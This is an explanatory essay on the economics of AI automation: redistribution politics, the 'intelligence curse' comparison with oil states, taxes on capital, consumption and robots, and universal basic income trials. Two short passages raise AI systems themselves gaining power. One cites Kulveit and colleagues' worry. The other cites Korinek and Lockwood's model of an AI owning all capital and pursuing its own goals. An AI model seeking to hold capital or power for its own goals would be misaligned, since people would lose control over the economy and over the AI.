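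Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century but became a full democracy only in 1919. Britain had weaker socialist parties and extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, each time after unrest. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament when he introduced the first of these reforms that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". British taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% by 1927, although the First World War also pushed them up. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also played a part, especially in giving women the vote.

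In this theory the poor get their power from the threat of revolt, so losing their jobs would not by itself remove that power. Greater inequality would even strengthen the threat, because the poor would have more to gain. But the model assumes that every revolution succeeds. In the example, if robots guarded the factories so well that rebels could capture less than 27% of the capital, revolution would leave the poor no better off, and the rich would have no reason to share anything. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away again, and for existing democracies this assumption matters most.

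### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that ordinary people will lose their leverage when AI does the work. They think powerful organizations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those organizations' hold on power. Technology companies, for instance, offer engineers free meals and laundry because rivals want to hire the same engineers. If machines bring in the money instead, they argue, nobody will profit from educating or employing people. Even if parents always want human teachers, that preference will not help if nobody has a reason to pay for schools.

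Drago and Laine compare a state that lives on AI with rentier states, which live on payments for a natural resource instead of taxes on their citizens' work. Oil supplies about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia. Many such countries have grown more slowly and stayed poorer than countries with more varied economies, a pattern that economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect. An oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and because oil runs out, its rulers have some reason to develop other industries. Neither limit would apply to a state that lived on AI.

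Kulveit and colleagues add that government payments could make the problem worse. Once most citizens live on state payments instead of paying the taxes that fund the state, the state has leverage over them and no longer depends on them. Payments would give people an income but weaken their ability to defend those payments if they later had to. This could happen without anyone planning it, as companies and governments hand over tasks to AI because their competitors do, and elections continue while officials rely more and more on AI to draft and apply the law. They also worry that AI systems themselves, instead of a few rich people, could end up with the power.

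These arguments describe incentives and do not show how likely the outcome is. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines a future in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely but very harmful event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Voters who saw that they were losing influence might interrupt that progress.

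### How oil states have treated their people

Living conditions can differ greatly between countries with similar oil income. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Most people in Equatorial Guinea remained very poor while the president's circle kept the money.

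The Intelligence Curse takes this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that most of the Gulf monarchies, and Oman especially, built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt. Like nineteenth-century Germany, they distributed money without giving up power. Drago and Laine doubt that this would work in an automated state. Rulers can withdraw concessions once the danger passes, and AI surveillance and armed drones could let them defeat a revolt before it grew.

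Norway is the hopeful case because its state fund, built from oil revenue, is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway had been a stable democracy with little corruption for decades before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway also gets only about 30% of its government revenue from oil, so the state still needs its citizens' work. Its example therefore cannot show whether a democracy would survive if the state no longer needed its citizens to work.

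The Democratic Republic of the Congo is a weaker example of the resource curse. It is one of the five poorest countries in the world despite having minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion. But those minerals are still in the ground, so rulers are not living on them, and war and misrule explain much of the poverty.

These cases suggest that the "resource curse" is not universal. Countries that had strong democratic institutions before the resource money arrived have mostly kept them, which is encouraging for today's democracies. Autocracies have shared the money when their rulers felt threatened, but automation could remove that threat.

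### Votes and the small cost of sharing

People without work could still vote for a share of output. Retired Americans already receive a large share without working, through Social Security and Medicare, and politicians rarely dare to cut these programs. The precedent is imperfect because retirees paid into the programs while they worked, and today's workers pay much of the cost. But it shows that voters can defend an income that does not come from current work, and that rich countries already have agencies that pay tens of millions of people every month.

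Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments limit taxes today partly to preserve the reward for working hard and starting companies, and this reason disappears when machines do both. People also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than a high salary. They think people can have political power because they are able to do damage as well as because they are useful, and that the ability to do damage may remain widespread after jobs are gone. They compare political power to physical fitness, which people used to get from manual work and now get by going to the gym.

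The ability to do damage is a dangerous basis for democracy, though, since one of their examples is a worker who threatens to release a virus. They also acknowledge that a government with a robot army might suppress revolts much more easily.

Voting majorities have not always used their power to protect their incomes. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, note that workers' political influence has declined since the "Age of Labor", the period after industrial workers won rights and higher pay. In the United States, rules on pay and working conditions have moved against workers even though workers are the majority. Korinek and Stiglitz, drawing on the political scientists Hacker and Pierson, blame an alliance between the rich and extremist groups, and measures that make voting harder or less effective. Most of Western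 Europe has kept a broad consensus in favor of social protection. Democracies may also struggle if the economy changes quickly. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, doubts that democratic institutions could cope with growth of 30% a year and double-digit unemployment at the same time.

The strongest reason for optimism is that sharing would take only about 5% of output once the imaginary country is rich enough. Owners who cared even slightly about other people, or about avoiding trouble, might agree to that. Drago and Laine object that a country paying a basic income could fall behind its rivals. Suppose two automated countries grow by 30% a year by reinvesting everything they produce, and one of them starts spending 5% of its income on a basic income. Its growth falls to 28.5%, and after 20 years its rival's economy is 26% larger. This probably overstates the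 loss, because owners everywhere spend some of their income on themselves. A gap of that size would matter mainly if the rival were hostile.

Low cost does not guarantee good treatment, however. A rich state could also keep people fed and housed without giving them any say.

### Two endings for the same robots

Brain's 2003 novel *Manna* describes such a state. Robots have taken almost every job in America, and anyone who cannot pay rent goes to a windowless dormitory. The narrator's roommate explains that the rich no longer need the residents. Each resident gets a bed in a five-by-ten-foot room, and robots serve acceptable meals. Robots politely turn back residents who walk too far from the building, and those who refuse receive an injection and wake up in their rooms. Elections still take place, but only candidates the rich support appear on the ballot. Cameras and robot guards make riots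 impossible.

In the other half of the story, the same kind of technology gives people in Australia a life of leisure. The founder of a company sold one billion shares at $1,000 each and spent the money on land, mines and automated factories. Everyone who lives there receives 1,000 credits a week without having to work, and a home costs between 100 and 500 credits.

Both societies feed people who have no job, but the Australians have an equal claim on the machines, so they do not depend on somebody else's decision to support them. Widerquist, reviewing the novel, calls it essentially a thought experiment, and as fiction it is not evidence of what would happen. Brain also makes the good ending fairly easy to reach, though people had to buy their shares while they still had $1,000, and the narrator escapes only because his father bought shares for him. The Australians are also dependent in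 another way. Their systems record everyone's movements and re-educate people who break the rules, so whoever controlled those systems would have great power over the shareholders.

### Countries that own none of the machines

Americans who lose their jobs to AI can at least vote in the country where the leading AI companies are based, unlike garment workers in Bangladesh.

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, mainly by importing machines and methods that made their underused workers more productive. The most successful East Asian economies started by exporting simple manufactured goods made with cheap labor, which brought jobs, foreign currency, tax revenue and know-how. They then moved to more complex products. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that automation removes this route to growth. If robots can sew a shirt for the same price anywhere, manufacturers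 have no reason to build factories where wages are low, and some production may return to rich countries. Trammell and Patel conclude that, under full automation, each country's relative income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with.

A simple version of Korinek and Stiglitz's model shows how a whole country can lose while the world gains. Suppose a country supplies 10% of the world's labor, owns no machines and lives on wages from exports. World output is 100 and the labor share is 60%, so:

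country's income = 10% × 60% × 100 = 6

Automation then raises world output to 120 and cuts the labor share to 45%. The country's income falls to 5.4, while the income of machine owners rises from 40 to 66. The country's loss could be covered with 2.3% of the owners' gain. A government could tax the winners to compensate the losers if they all lived in the same country, but no government can do this across borders.

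The loss might be temporary. Wages could recover as investors added machines, as in Caselli and Manning's theorem, unless the gain went to the owners of scarce land or other natural resources. But in a country that imports its food, even a temporary fall in export income could push many people below subsistence.

Natural resources would help only some countries. Gulf states are attracting data centers because they have plenty of energy. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, so the poorest countries would have a small share of that income even if they owned all of them. They do not own them all. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's resources, for example. AI could also reduce demand for some exports by helping factories use less material.

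AI could help poor countries by giving small farmers advice on crops, soil and weather that raises their harvests. Remote services could also provide some new exports, although services that are easy to move abroad are often easy to automate too. The economist Alex Imas, in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, points out that mobile banking spread further in Nigeria than in Germany because Nigeria skipped an older stage. Open-weight AI models could allow a similar leap by giving a country the technology, but it would still need machines, energy and money to use it on a large scale.

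### Claims across borders

An AI company can serve customers in a hundred countries and report most of its profit in one. Multinational companies can move profits to low-tax countries by setting the prices their branches charge one another. Korinek and Stiglitz discuss replacing this system with formulary apportionment, which divides a company's worldwide profit among countries according to a formula.

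How much a poor country could collect depends heavily on the formula. Suppose an AI company makes $100 billion in profit, and a poor country has 4% of its users but, because they pay little, only 1% of its sales. A formula based on sales would let the country tax $1 billion, raising $150 million at a 15% rate. A formula based on users would raise $600 million. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that a formula based only on sales could disadvantage developing countries. They also support weaker patent protection in poor countries and a global minimum tax on corporate profits, to stop countries from competing to offer the lowest rate.

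They also argue that a "universal" basic income should include everyone in the world. Paying $1,000 a year to 8 billion people would cost $8 trillion, about a quarter of what the US economy produces in a year. That would be affordable in a much richer world, but no existing institution could collect the money, and governments answer mainly to their own citizens.

A government that expects no help from abroad could buy shares in the companies that automate the work. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Trammell suggests that developing countries start soon, either through state funds or by helping citizens buy shares. He would also retrain workers, but gives that lower priority because AI could arrive too fast for retraining to work. Buying a broad index of shares would be enough if AI, like electricity, mostly enriched the companies that used it, but would work badly if a few private companies kept the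 gains.

The size of the fund a country needs depends on the return. A fund earning 5% needs $10,000 per person to pay each person $500 a year. If automation raised returns to 25%, $2,000 would be enough. Norway could build its fund by selling oil, but a country whose main export is cheap labor would have to save the money while that labor still earns a wage.

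## How governments could raise money when wages shrink

People without work can vote for a share of output, but they will receive it only if the government can collect the money. Rich countries raise most of their revenue from taxes on wages and on what people buy with them. In the United States, individual income taxes, which fall mostly on pay, brought in about half of federal revenue in the 2025 budget year. Payroll taxes, which fall only on earnings from work, brought in another third, and the corporate income tax a little under a tenth. Tariffs, excise duties and smaller taxes supplied the rest. States and cities add their own sales, property and income taxes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026, *Public finance in the age of AI*) put tax revenue across all levels of government at about 25% of GDP.

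### The tax rate on capital

Suppose a government pays for a transfer worth 10% of GDP with a new tax on capital income alone:

tax rate = transfer as a share of GDP ÷ capital share

The tax rate on capital income needed to fund the transfer is 25% when the capital share is 40%, 18% when it is 55%, and 11% when it is 90%. These rates leave out the revenue the government loses from taxes on wages, so they make sharing output look easier as automation proceeds than it would be. The last column of the table gives the total rate on capital income that would pay for the transfer and keep other revenue at 24% of GDP, assuming that existing taxes take 30% of labor income and 15% of capital income.

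| Capital share | Rate for the transfer alone | Revenue from existing taxes, share of GDP | Total rate on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 24.0% | 40% |
| 55% | 18% | 21.8% | 37% |
| 90% | 11% | 16.5% | 34% |

The total rate barely falls, because taxes on capital have to replace the lost wage taxes as well as fund the transfer. These figures also assume that capital income does not shrink in response to the tax. If owners hid or moved a fifth of it, the 25% rate in the first row would rise to 31%.

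Higher taxes on the remaining wages would not solve the problem. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a wage tax can raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = labor share ÷ (1 + elasticity of labor supply × labor share)

The elasticity measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If it is 0.5, a wage tax can raise at most 46% of output when the labor share is 60%, but only 9.5% when the labor share is 10%. At the lower share, even a 95% wage tax could not pay for the transfer.

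In the extreme scenario for 2030, the capital share is 55% and GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Even at its old tax rates, the government in the table would collect a smaller share of GDP but about a fifth more money than without AI. It could keep its current services running, but it would run short if it also had to support people who had lost their wages, or if the cost of its services rose with the economy.

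### What faster growth would do to US debt

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates how AI could change federal debt over the next 30 years if Congress passed no new laws. It starts from official projections, in which debt rises from 101% of GDP to 175%, and adds four scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Jobs | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
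|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official projection | – | – | – | 175% of GDP |
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | No change | Everyone, in proportion | 136% |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | No change | The top fifth | 126% |
| Job losses | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, participation down 1 | The top fifth | About 126% |
| Capital wins | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 | Capital owners in the top fifth | 126% |

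Debt ends up well above today's level in all four. In the last scenario GDP is 35% higher after 30 years, compared with 16% in the others, but debt is no lower than in the two before it, because the federal government taxes capital lightly. Dynan and her coauthors estimate the rate in steps:

- New equipment that earns just enough to cover its funding costs bears a tax of about 6%, and buildings about 21%, for a rough average of 10%.
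- Larger profits, and profits from existing assets, bear the 21% corporate tax and then about 9% when shareholders pay tax on their gains. Together these take 28% (1 − 0.79 × 0.91).
- If half the new income is of each kind, the average is 19%. Allowing for evasion lowers it to 15%.

The top fifth of households pay 25.9% of their total income in tax. Taxing capital income at that rate would reduce debt in the last scenario to 81% of GDP. Taxing capital lightly therefore costs the government 45 points of GDP over the period.

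Most of the improvement in the table comes from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. In the shared-gains scenario, lower spending relative to GDP accounts for 30 of the 39 points, and higher revenue for only 2. After people retire, their Social Security benefits rise with prices, not wages, and spending on defense and other programs that Congress funds each year falls from 6.1% of GDP to 4.5%. Congress has historically kept that spending roughly in line with GDP, so Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory. The scenarios also include no new payments to displaced workers. Borrowing to pay for a transfer of 10% of GDP would cancel a 49-point improvement in about five years.

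Even the last scenario is fairly mild. If workers' total income stays where it would have been without AI, the labor share falls from 60% to about 44%. The extreme scenario reaches that share by 2030.

### What each tax falls on

Most proposals for replacing wage taxes use one of seven taxes.

| Tax | What it falls on | Main ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Spending, whether from wages or wealth | Buying abroad or off the books, or postponing spending |
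| Corporate profit | Company profits after deductions | Reporting profits in low-tax countries |
| Capital income | Dividends, interest and gains from selling assets | Holding assets until death, since US heirs owe nothing on earlier gains |
| Wealth | The value of everything a person owns | Moving away, or undervaluing assets that have no market price |
| Land | The value of a site without its buildings | Attributing the value to the buildings |
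| Robots | Machines that replace workers | Using machines or software outside the legal definition |
| Compute or AI use | Computer chips, or the services that run on them | Running AI abroad or on one's own computers |

A tax does the least harm when it falls on a rent, which economists define as income beyond what the owner needs to carry on an activity. Land is the standard example because taxing it cannot reduce its supply. Korinek and Lockwood add radio frequencies, satellite orbits, unique datasets and monopoly profits. In principle, a government could take nearly all of a rent without discouraging the activity.

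In practice, rents are hard to identify. If ten firms each invest $1 billion in new AI systems and only one succeeds, the winner has to earn more than $10 billion for the gamble to be worthwhile. Its profit would look like a rent, but if firms expected the government to take it all, none of them would invest. Rent from land is easier to identify, but taxing it would raise too little. Even a tax that took all of the 5% of world income that goes to natural resources would pay for only half of the transfer. Trammell and Patel point out that nobody would want to own land if the tax exceeded its rent.

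Wealth taxes reach fortunes that produce little taxable income. In May 2026 the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman backed a proposed California tax that would take 5% of billionaires' wealth over five years. They cited an estimate that the state's billionaires had paid only 0.2% of their wealth a year in individual income tax. It is unclear whether the US Constitution allows a federal wealth tax. Zachary Liscow would instead restore earlier top rates on personal income and corporate profit and end the exemption for inherited gains. He estimates that existing taxes reach about 60% of the economic income of the richest 0.1%. His plan would not require officials to value private companies every year, but it would leave owners who never sell untaxed until they die.

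### Taxing spending instead of saving

Korinek and Lockwood recommend that governments move from taxing wages to taxing consumption as the labor share falls. They show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth:

equivalent rate on wages and existing wealth = consumption tax ÷ (1 + consumption tax)

A 50% consumption tax works like a 33% tax on both wages and existing wealth, so owners who have no wages still pay it when they spend their money.

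A consumption tax also leaves the reward for saving unchanged, unlike a tax on capital income. Someone who saves $100 at a 5% return has $432 after 30 years. If a tax takes a quarter of the return each year, the saver has $302, which is 30% less. At a return of 25%, which is possible in a highly automated economy, the same tax would leave the saver with 79% less. A consumption tax takes the same fraction no matter when the saver spends the money.

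A flat tax on spending can be progressive if the government divides the revenue equally among everyone. At a rate of 25%, a person who spends $20,000 pays $5,000 and a person who spends $1 million pays $250,000, but both receive the same payment. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labor, the government could raise the tax to bring consumption as close to equal as it liked, and owners would keep investing as before.

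Very high consumption taxes encourage evasion and push people toward untaxed work at home, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood find that once a government reaches the highest consumption tax it can enforce, some tax on capital income becomes worthwhile too. The consumption tax rate a government needs depends on how much people consume. Raising 25% of GDP from consumption alone would take a rate of 37.5% if people spend two-thirds of national income, but 62.5% if owners of capital reinvested so much that consumption fell to 40%.

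The change would be large, but it has precedents. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares it with the arrival of modern personal income taxes in the early twentieth century and the spread of value-added taxes (VATs) in the late twentieth century. A VAT collects tax at each stage of production and refunds businesses for the tax they paid on their purchases. Many countries already have one, but the United States has no federal VAT. Dynan and colleagues note that a consumption tax has a practical advantage for governments that act late, because they could introduce it after owners had made extraordinary gains but before the owners had spent most of them.

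### When most output never reaches a consumer

A consumption tax raises little if a few owners, or AI systems themselves, reinvest nearly everything. Korinek and Lockwood model the extreme case, in which an AI system owns all capital and spends part of the output on its own goals. People live entirely on revenue from taxing that capital. A higher tax rate gives them more now but leaves less capital to grow.

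In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. If people care more about having a steady income, the best rate is 11%. Suppose the AI system's capital would grow from $100 trillion to $120 trillion in a year without the tax. A 4% tax on the $120 trillion would pay people $4.8 trillion in the first year, and the payments would grow by 15% a year. An 11% tax would pay $13.2 trillion, but the payments would grow by only 7% a year. After about 14 years, the lower tax would pay more each year.

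The calculation shows how quickly to draw on the capital, but it assumes that a government could still collect taxes from systems that owned everything. That assumption is much more doubtful than the choice of rate.

### Robots, compute and AI use

Governments could tax robots, an idea Bill Gates revived in 2017. That year the European Parliament rejected a robot tax, while South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that buy automation equipment. Most of the theory treats a robot tax as a way to protect workers' pay, not to raise revenue.

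Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, find that governments should tax robots only until today's routine workers retire. Those workers can no longer switch occupations, whereas younger people can choose different careers. This conclusion depends on other careers being available, which full automation would rule out.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, give a different reason for a temporary tax on automation. Displaced workers take time to find new work, and many cannot borrow to get through the low-income years. Firms ignore this hardship and automate too much.

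The best tax rate on robots appears to be low. According to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, the economists Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimate it at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, given current US income taxes. The tax on a $100,000 robot would be at most $3,700, and taxing a million of them would raise at most $3.7 billion, about 0.01% of US GDP. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning also find that the best rate may fall as automation increases, even while inequality rises. These estimates are based on evidence about past robots, so they are a weak guide to taxing machines that could do most kinds of work.

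The current tax system may already favor machines over people. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $105 with a machine. A 15% payroll tax raises the cost of the worker to $115, so the firm automates even though the worker would be cheaper without the tax. Removing this bias is easier to justify than penalizing robots, because it makes production cheaper. But payroll taxes pay for most of Social Security and part of Medicare, and Americans tend to see those benefits as earned through work.

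A tax on AI used in production has the same weakness as a tax on robots. Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services when consumers buy them but exempt businesses, since taxing business use raises the cost of everything firms make with AI. But much of the AI that replaces workers runs inside businesses, so the government would collect nothing on it until customers bought the final product, and the tax would amount to an ordinary consumption tax.

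A fixed tax per unit of AI use would also go out of date quickly. A $1 tax on AI work that sells for $10 adds 10% to the price. If the cost falls 13-fold in a year, as Epoch AI's estimate implies, the same work sells for 77 cents and the tax more than doubles its price. ZNetwork's *AI populism could redeem the AI transition* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed an AI tax. Some supporters of such taxes mainly want to slow AI down so that society has time to adjust, and a tax that grows heavier each year would suit them.

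A high enough tax on machines would amount to a limit on automation. The economists Bond and Kremens compared a deliberate limit with a basic income and found the basic income better. Korinek and Suh's simulation of such a limit supports the same conclusion, because the lost output keeps growing. One advantage of a limit is that workers would not depend on the government to keep paying them.

### Whether capital would leave or stop growing

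Investors can escape a national tax on capital by building their next factory somewhere else. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make this easier. Today a factory needs skilled workers nearby, but robots could work almost anywhere, perhaps even at sea or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction. Faster growth would also speed up the move. Suppose investors own equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one country raises its tax. If they then reinvest all their returns from both countries in the other one, it will have twice as much capital as the high-tax country after about eight years at a 5% return, or less than two years at 25%.

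Taxing owners where they live would limit the revenue lost when machines move abroad, because people move less readily than machines. The United States already taxes its citizens on their worldwide income. But a country cannot tax foreign owners this way, and a consumption tax raises little where most people are poor. Countries whose residents own few of the machines would therefore benefit least from either tax.

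Taxing capital might also lead owners to save less. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* finds that American workers would do best if the government lowered capital taxes and transfers during the transition, because owners would then invest more. But the policy would benefit workers only as much as a 0.7% rise in consumption, compared with 21.6% for entrepreneurs. Workers would have little reason to support it, especially if the owners' larger fortunes brought them more political power.

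### The case for a worldwide tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a highly progressive tax on capital or its income, applied worldwide, would be "essentially the only way" to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They accept that it would do much more economic harm than capital taxes do today, because growth in an automated economy comes from accumulating machines, so a lower saving rate would permanently slow it. To reduce this harm, they would tax large inheritances most heavily, since people seem to care less about what their heirs receive than about their own future spending, and about half of what they leave is money they did not live long enough to use.

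Albrecht criticizes this claim in particular, and his point that savers require a minimum return is a reason to doubt it. If they require 3% after tax, a 25% tax means that the next machine has to earn 4% after depreciation. Owners therefore stop adding machines sooner, which lowers output and the wages of anyone who still works alongside the machines. Workers would then bear part of a tax aimed at owners.

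In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government can replace any tax on capital income with a higher consumption tax that raises the same revenue and leaves everyone at least as well off. Taxing capital is therefore not the only way to share income, though the proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that their earning ability never changes. Each country can also collect a consumption tax from its own buyers without a worldwide agreement.

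In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax would cause no inefficiency in a simple automated economy. They object that ownership would still become completely concentrated. The rich might also postpone spending until a friendlier government lowered the rate. The disagreement is partly about what the tax is for. A consumption tax could be enough to give everyone a decent income for as long as voters can defend it. But to stop a few families from owning nearly everything and gaining the power that comes with it, governments have to redistribute capital itself, through taxes or public ownership.

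Redistributing capital through taxes would require international cooperation that has barely begun. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt groups based in the United States from its main rules. Tax havens have small economies today because they have few workers, so large countries can easily put pressure on them. Trammell and Patel warn that in an automated world, a haven that attracted enough machines could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. They hope that AI will make tax agreements easier to monitor and enforce, though they call this hope "tenuous".

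## Universal basic income: its cost and what trials have found

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment of the same amount to everyone, with no means test and no duty to work. It is the simplest way for a government to share out tax revenue. Kasy and Lehner (2026), in *Welfare for the 21st century*, note that officials would not need to monitor recipients, and that a payment everyone gets carries no stigma.

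### The same incomes by different routes

Two other policies guarantee an income without paying everybody. A guaranteed minimum income tops up the income of anyone below a set minimum. A negative income tax pays people who earn little, gradually reduces the payment as they earn more, and becomes an ordinary tax above a certain income.

Suppose four adults earn nothing, $8,000, $40,000 and $144,000 a year. Under a UBI, the government pays each of them $12,000 and taxes all earnings at 25%, which raises the $48,000 it needs. Under a negative income tax, it subtracts a quarter of each person's earnings from $12,000 and pays them the result, or collects that amount from them if the result is negative.

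| Earnings | UBI received | Tax paid | Negative income tax | Final income under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | Receives $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $8,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 | Receives $10,000 | $18,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $10,000 | Receives $2,000 | $42,000 |
| $144,000 | $12,000 | $36,000 | Pays $24,000 | $120,000 |

All four people end up with the same income under both policies, although the government sends out $48,000 under a UBI and $24,000 under a negative income tax. A UBI arrives every month, while a negative income tax requires the tax office to know what people earn, so someone who loses a job in March may wait for the money. Any income test can also miss people. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal Basic Income* that applying for benefits takes time and can be demeaning, which discourages some of the neediest, and that officials make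 mistakes about who qualifies.

A guaranteed minimum income of $12,000 would cost only $16,000 in this example. But the person who earns $8,000 would receive $4,000 and end up with $12,000, the same as the person who earns nothing, so working would not raise their income.

### Gross and net cost

A UBI of $1,000 a month for every American adult would cost:

270 million adults × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion a year

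US GDP is about $32 trillion and the federal government spends roughly $7 trillion, so the UBI would cost a tenth of GDP and a little under half of federal spending. That cost is about the size of the transfer the previous section used to calculate tax rates on capital.

This gross cost exaggerates how much money changes hands, because most people who pay the tax also receive the payment. The four people above pay $48,000 in tax and get it all back, but only $24,000 moves from one person to another. That is the net cost. With a flat tax:

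- net gain = payment − tax rate × income
- break-even income = payment ÷ tax rate

The break-even income in the example is $48,000, which is also the average income of the four. Whenever a flat tax exactly pays for a UBI, a person with the average income breaks even. A few very high incomes pull the average above what most people earn, so most people receive more than they pay in tax.

The gross cost still matters because it determines the tax rate. A person who earns another $1,000 pays $250 more tax on it than before. Under a negative income tax, the person loses the same $250 through a smaller payment.

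Automation raises the net cost of a UBI as a share of its gross cost. Suppose ten people own all the capital in an imaginary country of 1,000 adults. Giving each adult a UBI of $12,000 costs $12 million, however many of them have jobs.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| National income | $50 million | $100 million |
| Flat tax needed | 24% | 12% |
| Net cost | $4.7 million | $11.5 million |
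| Net cost, share of national income | 9% | 12% |

Before automation, each of the 600 workers pays as much in tax as they receive from the UBI, and the money moves from the ten owners to the 390 people without an income. After automation, nearly everyone is a net recipient. With mass unemployment, the net cost is therefore almost the same as the gross cost, although supporters of a UBI often defend it by pointing out that the net cost is much smaller. The tax rate is lower after automation only because the country is richer.

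### The main trials

Researchers have tested payments like these in several countries. The table lists the four best-known recent trials and Alaska's dividend, a permanent program that pays every resident a yearly sum from the state's oil fund.

| Place and period | Who received money | Payment | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–2023 | 1,000 people aged 21–40 on low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | 2,000 similar people who got $50 a month |
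| Kenya, from 2018 | Every adult in 195 villages | About $22.50 a month for 2 or 12 years, or about $500 at once | 100 villages without payments |
| Finland, 2017–2018 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for two years in place of unemployment benefits | Others on the usual benefits |
| Germany, 2021–2024 | 107 people aged 21–40 who lived alone | €1,200 a month for three years | 1,580 similar people |
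| Alaska, since 1982 | All residents | A yearly dividend, $1,200 in 2026 | A weighted mix of other states |

The nonprofit OpenResearch ran the American trial, and the charity GiveDirectly ran the Kenyan one. All four trials assigned the payments at random, so later differences between the groups are probably effects of the payments.

### What happened to work

The American trial found the clearest reduction in work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and the share who were working or looking for work was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by 29 cents. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure.

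Recipients stayed out of work 0.8 months longer, on top of an average of 7.8, but did not find the better jobs that some supporters hoped the payments would let them hold out for. The results rule out even small improvements in job quality and any wage gain of more than 60 cents. Recipients were also no more likely to start a business, though younger ones may have studied more.

*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the payments in Germany did not change employment, but that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less and a few moved to part-time jobs. This cost the government about €90 a month per recipient in lost taxes and social insurance contributions, or 7.5% of the payment, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no loss. The American result implies a similar cost, because at a tax rate of 25%, 29 cents less income per dollar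 paid means 7 cents less tax.

The German and American trials' findings on employment are compatible, although news reports often contrast them. The German trial had only 107 recipients, so it can rule out only changes of more than five percentage points, and the American drop was 3.9 points.

The Finnish trial left unemployed people's incomes unchanged but let them keep the €560 if they found work. Someone who took a job paying €2,000 a month ended up about €1,150 better off, compared with €690 under the usual rules. In *Removing Welfare Traps* (2021), Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen found that in the first year recipients worked only 1.5 days more than the control group's average of 49 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap grew to 6.6 days in the second year, but by then Finland had tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefits, a change that affected the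 two groups differently. Recipients had no duty to look for work, but most kept using job services.

Alaska's dividend is smaller but has lasted for more than forty years. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, found that it had no effect on employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that recipients spend the money locally, which creates jobs that offset any drop in willingness to work.

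The US government tested negative income taxes in four trials between 1968 and 1980 and found larger reductions in work, especially among women. However, many participants dropped out or misreported their incomes. Two newer American programs, one that paid $400 a month for nine months and one that pays low-income mothers $333 a month for six years, found no significant effect on employment.

Together, these studies suggest that a payment of this size reduces work by between 0% and about 6%. They give little support to the fear that most people would stop working.

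### Well-being, health and spending

The American and German results differ much more on well-being. Recipients in Texas and Illinois felt better and less stressed in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second. In Germany, the improvement lasted. In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) report that mental health improved enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Life satisfaction rose even more, and about nine-tenths of the overall gain remained 18 months after the payments ended.

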